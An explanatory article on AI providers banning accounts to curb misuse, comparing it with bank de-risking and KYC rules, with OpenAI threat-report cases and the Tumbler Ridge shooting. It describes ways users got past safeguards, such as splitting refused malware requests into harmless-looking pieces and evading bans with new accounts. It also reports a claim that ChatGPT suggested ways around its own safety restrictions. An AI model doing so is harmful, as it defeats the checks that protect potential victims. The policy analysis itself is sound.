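# Cutting off access to AI models to stop misuse, and what it costs others

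## How AI providers end access, and what bank de-risking is

Access revocation, or a ban, ends a user's or organisation's right to use an AI model, temporarily or permanently. The provider, the company that runs the model, decides who may use it. Providers close accounts when they suspect fraud, violence or other misuse, but also for reasons that have little to do with harm, and some of the people they cut off have done nothing wrong.

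Banks have had a similar power to cut off customers for much longer. Laws against money laundering require them to monitor their customers, and many banks responded by no longer serving entire industries and countries. Writers on AI policy have since proposed copying parts of those laws, and there is a long record of how such requirements affect ordinary bank customers.

### Accounts, keys and end users

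Most people use AI models through an app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A customer's software can send requests to the same models through an application programming interface (API). Each request includes an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer's account. Anyone who has the key can use the account, so a thief's requests look like the owner's.

An account can belong to one person or to an organisation, which puts many members under one contract. Anthropic applies consumer terms to its individual plans and commercial terms to API, Team and Enterprise customers. An organisation's end users are the people who use a product it has built on the model. They usually have no contract with the provider and may not know which model they are using.

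A ban can also affect people who broke no rules. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, and Anthropic may suspend the customer if "any User" breaks the usage policy. Suppose a firm sells a homework app to 40,000 pupils and sends all their questions through one account. If one pupil uses the app to write threats, Anthropic may suspend the firm, and the other 39,999 pupils would lose the app too. Members of an organisation run a similar risk, because Anthropic sometimes puts an organisation "on hold" for unusual activity, and the hold also applies to members whose own accounts are in good standing.

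### Grounds for a ban

Harmful use is the most familiar reason for closing an account. OpenAI says it may close accounts for conduct such as child exploitation, facilitating violence, harassment and fraud. One of its older help pages also lists nudity, spam and intellectual property, so the category ranges from serious crimes to ordinary content moderation. OpenAI tells users that discussing a sensitive topic will not, by itself, lead to permanent closure.

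Fraud can involve a customer who misuses a model to run scams, or a fraudster who breaks into someone else's account. In the second case, OpenAI may restrict the account even though its owner is the victim. The company treats this as a security restriction, separate from its safety suspensions.

Providers can also end access because of where customers are or who controls them. Anthropic lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among its reasons for bans. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives legal, regulatory and security reasons for its regional restrictions, and argues that authoritarian governments can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. This is a kind of safety argument, but it applies to a whole class of customers, regardless of what any one of them asked the model to do.

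Ban evasion means returning after a ban, for instance by opening a new account under another name. OpenAI's rule against circumventing access restrictions would cover it. Whether evasion matters for safety depends on the reason for the original ban. A scammer who comes back is dangerous, but a student who hides her country may not be.

Breaches of commercial terms mostly concern the provider's business. Anthropic's customers may not use its services to build a competing product, train a competing model or reverse-engineer the service, and they may not resell access without approval. The resale rule also serves safety, because a reseller (an intermediary that resells access to a provider's model) can hide who is using the model. Other clauses, which have no safety purpose, let Anthropic suspend a customer if the customer has unpaid bills, if serving the customer would materially raise Anthropic's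 costs, or if one of Anthropic's own suppliers has cut Anthropic off.

OpenAI can also cut off users who fail age or identity checks, and Anthropic bans users under 18. Because providers ban accounts for so many reasons, the total number of bans is a poor measure of how much misuse a provider has stopped.

### From automated flag to appeal

Enforcement usually starts with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags or blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes detecting misuse with classifiers that output a probability of harm, readings of the model's internal activity, and human audits of what the model has written. It suggests that a provider could restrict a user who often triggers these monitors. Anthropic already bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds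 of violating behaviour across the entire API account, so a customer with many end users is held responsible for their combined behaviour.

Both companies offer a review that users can request after a restriction, but neither promises on its help pages that a person will look at a flagged account before first restricting it.

A warning leaves the account open. OpenAI asks the recipient to read the policy, change their conduct and meet any deadline in the notice, and it may close the account if violations continue. OpenAI commits to sending warnings only for "some policy violations", so it can close an account without warning the user first.

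Suspension limits access for a period, and it is the fastest way for Anthropic to cut off a commercial customer under its contract. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end the contract for convenience, and it must give a customer in material breach 30 days to fix the problem. It may terminate immediately only if it reasonably believes that the law forbids the service. But it can suspend access without advance notice when it "reasonably believes or determines" that a customer or end user has broken the rules. It promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore service once the problem is fixed. The suspension clause sets no maximum length and excludes liability for the customer's losses. A business that depends on the API could therefore lose access overnight while its contract remains in force.

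Termination permanently ends the provider's relationship with the customer. Someone Anthropic has banned from an individual plan can still log in to delete the account or export data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

Anyone who thinks the decision was a mistake can appeal. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its notification email and has a form for people who cannot open that email. OpenAI asks for account details, an explanation and, if someone else may have used the account, the dates and the steps taken to secure it. Anthropic requires users to log in to the banned account to reach its appeal form, and its Safeguards team can then investigate. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the provider lifting the ban. These appeals are internal to the company and separate from any legal right to contest a closure.

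Anthropic added an identity check to this process in 2026. A privacy policy taking effect on 8 July let the company ask for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a facial geometry template, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A spokesperson said the check was a way to appeal for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned.

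### Counting mistakes

A false positive is a lawful user or request that a provider wrongly treats as misuse, such as a nurse who loses her account after asking about overdoses. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are misusing the service. If 1,000 accounts in a million are doing so, the base rate is 0.1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are misusing the service. If a provider flags 100 accounts and 30 belong to misusers, precision is 30 per cent. Displacement is an excluded user's move to another provider, tool or channel. For example, a banned scammer might download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run, so no provider can revoke access to it.

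Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write $b$ for the base rate, $s$ for the share of misusers that the system flags and $f$ for the share of lawful users that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

A hypothetical service has a million accounts, and 0.1 per cent of them (the base rate) belong to misusers. Its classifier flags 90 per cent of misusers and 1 per cent of lawful users, which means 900 of the 1,000 misusers and 9,990 of the 999,000 lawful users. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are misusers, is about 8 per cent, so it flags roughly eleven lawful users for every misuser. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the same classifier's precision would be almost half.

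Human review can correct many of these errors. But if reviewers confirmed every real misuser and cleared 95 per cent of the innocent users flagged, about 500 lawful users would still lose their accounts, along with the 900 misusers. Banks face the same problem because, as *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) notes, potential laundering cases are only a small fraction of all transactions.

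### Money-laundering rules and de-risking

Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks to detect, report and prevent the movement of criminal money. National governments base these laws on global standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 over concern about drug money.

*‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (2024), a study of account closures, sets out four checks that a bank must make. The bank identifies the customer and verifies their identity from independent documents. It finds out who actually controls the customer, which matters when the customer is a company. It builds a risk profile from the purpose of the account and from sanctions lists, and it monitors transactions for anything that does not fit the profile. Know your customer (KYC) is the usual name for establishing who a customer is and what the service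 is for.

Banks monitor customers much as AI providers do, but human judgment has a more established role. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) describes how a bank officer reviews each alarm and either dismisses it or reports it to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports. Closing the account is a separate decision.

Since 2012 the FATF has required a risk-based approach, with stricter checks on riskier customers and, where national law allows, simpler ones for the rest. De-risking departs from this approach. FATF (2014) defined it as financial institutions "terminating or restricting business relationships with clients or categories of clients" in order "to avoid, rather than manage, risk". The FATF's standards do not demand "zero failure", and they require a bank to end a relationship only when it cannot mitigate the risk,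 judged case by case. Dropping entire classes of customer without weighing their individual risk is contrary to the standards. The FATF also called it a misconception to attribute de-risking to anti-money-laundering rules alone, since profit and reputation also play a part.

"De-banking" is a broader term for account closures for any reason. The 2024 study proposes using "de-risking" only where risk is the main reason, and notes that even this term reflects the bank's perspective. The bank reduces its own exposure, but the customers move to less regulated services or to cash, where the authorities see less of their activity. The FATF had given the same warning ten years earlier.

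In Britain, de-risking has most affected money transmitters, charities and financial technology firms, according to *De-risking*, a page from the country's financial regulator, the FCA. When it issued new guidance on financial inclusion in 2025, the FATF acknowledged that most people without access to financial services are not higher risk, and that cost or a lack of formal documents keeps them out.

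Some of the exclusion came from banks doing more than the law required. In 2011, researchers in South Africa interviewed bank compliance officers about a basic account for people on low incomes, for which the law allowed simpler identity checks. Some banks had kept the full checks anyway. The officers mentioned unclear rules, expensive changes to computer systems, fear of penalties (including personal ones) and regulators who seemed intolerant of error.

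### Proposals to bring KYC to AI

The comparison with banks entered AI policy when Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, urged the US government to impose KYC rules on the cloud companies that rent out the chips used to train models. They used banking as a model because they saw it as the most mature case of private intermediaries verifying customers, keeping records and reporting to the state. Cloud access also had an advantage over the sale of chips, because the provider could shut it off at any time.

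Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which they suggested setting at the amount used to train leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. They expected it to cover a handful of models and burden few firms. It did not cover the everyday running of finished models, which is what API customers pay for. They drew lessons from finance about cost, enforcement and evasion. Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274.1 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers began splitting their payments to stay under the limit, and Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try the same with large training runs. They also suggested that a customer from a country on the FATF's high-risk list might count as a "high-risk" case for reporting to the government.

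A government version followed in January 2024, when the US Department of Commerce proposed customer identification programmes for cloud providers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule would also have covered the providers' foreign resellers. A March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

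In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), experts disagreed about know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Several thought that KYC could deter less sophisticated misusers, especially in areas such as biological and chemical weapons. Many doubted that it would stop states or work for models that people run on their own machines, and they raised concerns about privacy and the exclusion of some groups of users. Some cited finance as a good precedent, while others pointed to KYC's limits there. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls KYC for computing power "a natural extension of its success in finance". *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports the objection that KYC for cloud providers would conflict with privacy rules.

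Companies meanwhile introduced their own checks. Nvidia's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes KYC screening for "users with high output needs". In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that wanted API access to its advanced models. A consultant who spoke to IT Brew (2025) compared this to the KYC rules for cryptocurrency. An identity document can be used to verify only one organisation in any 90-day period, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. OpenAI tells users in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it can make no exceptions to its identity checks. Anthropic asks some users for an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it does not accept digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents.

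These checks apply to people who use models, a much larger and more varied group than the few developers Egan and Heim had in mind. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argued that identification and record-keeping duties could in principle extend from training to use, but that nobody had worked out how. A training customer is large, identifiable and committed to a long job, whereas an API provider receives vast numbers of small requests, many generated by other software. Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording who rented a cluster of chips.

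## Bans on identified misusers and where they went next

Misusers who lose an account keep their aims, their money and usually their access to other models, so a ban can normally, at most, make misuse slower and more expensive. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical developer offers a model that could help someone cause large-scale harm, and has to show that its safeguards keep the risk below a chosen level.

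### Bans as lost time

The attacker in the example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. When an account keeps sending suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends it. If the requests continue, the developer warns the user and then closes the account. Staff review the worst incidents and report them to the authorities. Without the identity checks, a banned user could open a new account in minutes.

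To test the safeguards, the developer pays a red team to try to get past them. The testers work through a list of harmful requests while the developer records how long each answer takes to obtain. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds time to their score. It lets them keep the account because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. To decide how much time to add, the developer runs a separate "ban evaluation", in which other testers try to get around the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

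Suppose an attacker with an unrestricted model would make $Q$ harmful requests a day, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Let $E(r)$ be the extra time it takes to get those requests past the safeguards, including time lost to bans. If $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the chances of success after $t$ days without and with safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

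The attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later. To take an invented case, someone who needs 60 answers and asks for two a day would finish in 30 days with an unrestricted model. If he loses his account three times and needs ten days to get back in each time, he finishes in 60. The yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts, $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. A delay of 30 days would probably stop a person who gives up after six weeks. It would make much less difference to someone prepared to spend a year.

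Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. They assume that novices need at least two weeks to succeed, that novices make a fixed number of attempts a year, spread evenly over time, and that each attempt is independent of the others. They also assume that the AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes, that attackers send the same requests in the same order as they would to an unrestricted model, and that attackers gain nothing from sending more than a fixed number a day. The assumption that attempts are independent looks doubtful for bans in particular, because people who find a way back in can tell others.

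The developer also allows itself a month to fix its safeguards if they fail. In the example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a method that defeats all the safeguards appears, so a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and the whole calculation a toy model. They give no figure for how many days a ban actually delays anyone.

The calculation also favors the developer when attackers move to a rival. The developer's score is the risk with its assistant on the market minus the risk without it, and other companies' models are presumably available in both cases. An attacker who leaves for a rival and succeeds there adds nothing to the first developer's score, although the victims are no better off.

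Clymer and colleagues were considering slow, large-scale harms, and they say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious damage. Most of the misusers OpenAI reports banning are scammers and propagandists. A scammer who wants a message translated needs only one request, and almost any model can translate it.

### Whom OpenAI banned, and on what evidence

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024. By October 2025, when it released *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, it had described more than 40 networks that broke its rules.

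OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scammers had bought social media ads for a dating and escort service, aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the men and sent them to the messaging app Telegram, where they dealt with both workers using ChatGPT and automated replies from the API. The men paid for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks". The scammers then invented a final large fee, collected it and blocked them.

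OpenAI's evidence came mostly from the scammers themselves. A few of them asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Others had it write daily reports listing each victim and the amount they hoped to eventually extract. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own figures suggested they were taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. It did not report whether the scam continued after the ban.

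Losing the API account may have been more disruptive than losing ChatGPT. A worker can switch to another chatbot right away, but an automated receptionist stops answering until someone connects it to a different model, which might take a competent programmer an afternoon.

Outside evidence sometimes confirms that OpenAI banned the right people. It closed the accounts of another group, also very likely in Cambodia, that posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims. The FBI and at least one of the law firms the group impersonated had issued public warnings about the same scam.

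The evidence was thinner for a handful of accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the requests looked like ordinary recruitment, and it could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails. The users claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, worked mainland business hours and used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Their emails also resembled the approaches that foreign intelligence services make to officials. OpenAI concluded that the users were hiding behind a fake company and that this pointed to a "possible intention" to recruit sources. That may well be right, but a real recruiter in Shanghai would share several of these traits, and a provider that bans accounts based on such patterns will sometimes ban a legitimate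 user.

OpenAI says a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. It therefore looks at how an account behaves over time instead of judging single requests. This should reduce mistakes, but it means outsiders cannot check a ban by reading any one exchange.

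### What the operations lost with ChatGPT

How much a ban hurts an operation depends on how much it relied on the model, and many of these relied on it only lightly. One user whom OpenAI linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most popular drew over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular drew 57 on an account with 827. The audience therefore seems to have come from the accounts and had little to do with who or what wrote the text. A ban by OpenAI stops such a user from writing posts with ChatGPT but leaves the accounts in place, since only X can remove them.

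OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking developer who used several accounts to work on password-stealing malware. ChatGPT refused his openly malicious requests, so he asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that he had gained abilities he couldn't have got from public sources. This is reassuring about the model, but it also limits what the ban can have achieved, because he could replace the convenience he lost.

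*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank. OpenAI's models had written the social media posts but not the articles on the institute's website, and closing the accounts did not affect the site. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

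In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian campaign. OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The Russian campaign was the first it had disrupted at Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that they also used it to make fake leaked documents. But much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.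 The most successful operation OpenAI has reported could therefore have continued without ChatGPT, though its operators would have had to write more themselves.

### Where they went

The best-documented move away from ChatGPT followed a refusal, while the user's account was still open. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The six-part plan included negative comments about her, complaints from fake foreign residents and anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report followed the draft plan's structure, without the section on Inner Mongolia, and described hashtags that OpenAI's investigators then found on X and other sites.

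OpenAI doesn't know which tools the campaign used instead. In other reports, the user claimed that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open-weight models that they could run on their own machines. An account that posted the campaign's cartoons had labelled four of its five as AI-generated, and OpenAI's models did not appear to have made them. OpenAI later banned the user but has not reported what that person did next. The case shows that a determined and well-staffed operation can continue after a model refuses its request, but not what difference a ban would have made.

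The campaign achieved little. In late November 2025, its most-watched YouTube video had four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user said social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals probably did more to limit the campaign than ChatGPT's refusal.

The clearest example of what misusers do after a ban is "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI first disrupted in 2024. By October 2025, OpenAI had caught it using ChatGPT again and banned more accounts. This time the operators made far fewer images, wrote scripts for short news videos, and had ChatGPT compose video prompts that seemed meant for other companies' models. Some of the videos included an AI-generated newsreader, and OpenAI could not establish which service had produced it. The operators were therefore also using other companies' tools,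 although nobody outside the operation knows whether the first ban was the reason.

OpenAI also banned the ChatGPT accounts of a Chinese network that had used them to write posts about Vietnam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found some of the network's X accounts, which had stayed active after the ban. The network's operators may have switched to another model or gone back to writing by hand. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) noted that an X account in a newly discovered Chinese operation had shared some of the same images as this network, but the company considered the overlap too weak to prove a connection.

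OpenAI found that scam centres, too, very often respond to disruption by starting again with a few changes, probably to avoid detection. One group asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In August 2026 OpenAI blocked new registrations as well as closing accounts to stop scammers in Poipet, a Cambodian border town, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Such a block works only if the company can recognise returning scammers, and the more broadly it guesses who they are, the more innocent people nearby it shuts out.

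Many groups already use models from several providers, so if one bans them, they can carry on with the others the same day. One user, probably from Russia, wrote pro-Russian articles about Africa and asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. A Chinese-language group that used ChatGPT for phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, also researched how to automate the work with DeepSeek.

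In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation that had used its models, and OpenAI then linked the operation to an actor it had disrupted in 2024. The order of events suggests that the actor moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but the actor could equally have been using both from the start.

Anthropic has also reported on bans against larger opponents. In November 2025 it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Whenever Anthropic closed one account, the networks behind them replaced it, so in the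 terms of the safety case, a single ban delayed these users by almost no time.

A customer can also leave before the provider acts. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham wrote in the Guardian that day that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August story. Their intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud. On this account, the press coverage prompted the unit to move its data, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. A state agency with money and technical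 staff can change suppliers in a way that a small firm cannot. Disabling the services still matters if the provider's aim is to avoid taking part in surveillance, even when the surveillance continues elsewhere.

### What delay and shared intelligence are worth

Bans can still be useful when some misusers return. The two Chinese groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, although they could have used Chinese models without one. OpenAI could not say why. People rarely go around a block to reach something no better than what they already have, so losing ChatGPT probably left these groups with a tool they liked less. Small fraudsters may have fewer alternatives and less patience, so some may give up after a ban, but threat reports would not mention these successes.

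Nobody has measured how many banned users return. A proper test of bans would need a control group of similar operations that a provider detected and left alone, and a company is unlikely to let something like a romance scam continue for comparison. The reports are a poor substitute because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it learns where a banned user went only if it recognises them on its own service or another company tells it. "Stop News" therefore shows that some users return, but not how many.

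Comparing an operation before and after a ban can also mislead. OpenAI lowered its rating of "Stop News" from Category 3 in 2024 to Category 2 in 2025 because French government researchers and others had shown that the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fake. The lower rating corrected OpenAI's overestimate of the operation's original influence, so it is not evidence that the ban worked.

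The case for sharing intelligence is stronger because its results are easier to see. OpenAI found the user who wrote pro-Russian articles about Africa through a lead from Meta, and Meta removed the Facebook pages that carried some of that user's work. OpenAI regularly passes technical details of banned accounts to other companies, and Anthropic's published report allowed it to connect the two influence operations. Sharing also partly addresses displacement, since a banned user may move to a provider that has already been warned. But if one company bans someone by mistake, sharing could spread the error to others.

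Most of this value, though, comes from investigating an account, and a closed account yields no new information. If OpenAI had banned the Chinese law-enforcement user as soon as ChatGPT refused to help with the Takaichi plan, it would not have seen the status report two weeks later. But watching an account can also do harm, because the company continues to serve someone it suspects. The harm was small for a propaganda campaign whose most popular video had four views. The Indonesian romance scam had perhaps hundreds of new victims a month, so dozens more people would have lost money during each week of watching. The case for an immediate ban is much stronger there, even if the scammers soon switched to another model.

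## The Tumbler Ridge attacker's banned ChatGPT account

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had spent several days describing scenes of gun violence. It did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant before shooting herself.

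### What OpenAI saw, and who decided

Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's fullest account of the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning".

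About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the Canadian police before management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Mother Jones (2026) noted that OpenAI later confirmed this sequence of events.

Victims and witnesses who are suing OpenAI allege that its investigators saw "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who police the town. Bond (2026) reported for NPR, in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that the plaintiffs say the global affairs team, which is led by Chris Lehane and handles public relations, rejected the advice. One complaint makes part of this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but has no direct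 knowledge of it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and said the investigators report to Kwon.

The answer affects what OpenAI needs to fix. If reviewers honestly judged that the case fell short of the company's threshold, the threshold was too high. If executives overruled reviewers who thought the case met it, a better-worded threshold would not help much, because the executives could overrule them again.

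Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban and kept using ChatGPT. Organised groups routinely replace banned accounts, and a teenager was able to do the same. OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who return, including those banned for violent activity, but it did not detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Something in the account must have linked it to her, but O'Leary did not explain what it was or why the system had missed it. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, writes that she used "various accounts" after the ban, but OpenAI has acknowledged only one.

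OpenAI was also slow to speak up after the attack. It met with British Columbia officials the next day in a previously scheduled meeting and, according to the province, did not mention the banned account. SeekYourSounds reports that OpenAI asked the province for an RCMP contact the following day. The company says it approached the police proactively.

### A threshold of imminent harm

In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". That is hard to establish from a chat log, because someone can describe shootings for days without naming a place, a weapon or a date. A reviewer who has only the text may find the threat credible but have no grounds for calling it imminent.

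OpenAI has since relaxed the test. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now cover users who may be about to commit an attack even if they do not discuss "the target, means, and timing". Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new rules, she said, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

It is unclear when the new rules took effect. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", and OpenAI did not give Global News an exact date despite repeated requests. If the rules changed before February, then for some time OpenAI had a policy under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar, but no reason to reopen her file. Solomon's next request dealt with this gap. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in early March Solomon asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,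 to have the company re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the RCMP.

Ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February, two days before the letter. Solomon told reporters they were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. O'Leary then promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users with priority for the most dangerous, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated flags should be. She also said ChatGPT would direct people in distress to local helplines.

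These commitments are voluntary, and some critics wanted legal duties. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned online harms law. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the case exposed the risk of letting companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats.

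### What courts and regulators have found so far

By early December 2026, OpenAI faced many claims, but very few findings had been made. Seven families sued in April and another 30 plaintiffs in September, all in California. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the second group of lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province itself sued on 21 September. It wants damages towards costs including a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian.

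Much of the dispute has been over documents. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In February, the province's privacy commissioner asked for OpenAI's policies and details of its dealings with Van Rootselaar. When the company did not comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the documents. OpenAI asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). The commissioner is looking at how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour, so the investigation may not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police.

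On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the chats made public. *Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) reported that she allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making explosives or other weapons. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's continuing investigation and British Columbia's privacy law to argue for secrecy, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for it. The judge rejected OpenAI's further argument that a federal communications privacy law covered the accounts, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

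Until those records are available, public information about the second account depends on Mother Jones. In September the magazine published what it presented as Van Rootselaar's conversations and reported that, after the ban, ChatGPT had suggested ways around its safety restrictions. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources.

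British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It could have, but only if officers had also taken a report about a chat log seriously, found grounds to act, and done something whose effect lasted eight months, such as removing guns from the home. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar, according to Mother Jones, and that had not led them to stop her. A report from OpenAI might have made them act, or it might have made no difference. OpenAI's admission that it would refer the account today is strong evidence that its old threshold was wrong, but much weaker evidence of what the police would have done.

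### How banks report a suspicion

When OpenAI closed the first account, it could no longer monitor a user it had just judged dangerous enough to ban, and nobody outside the company learned that she might be a danger. Her second account had no record of the ban. A bank, by contrast, has to report suspicious activity whether or not it closes the account.

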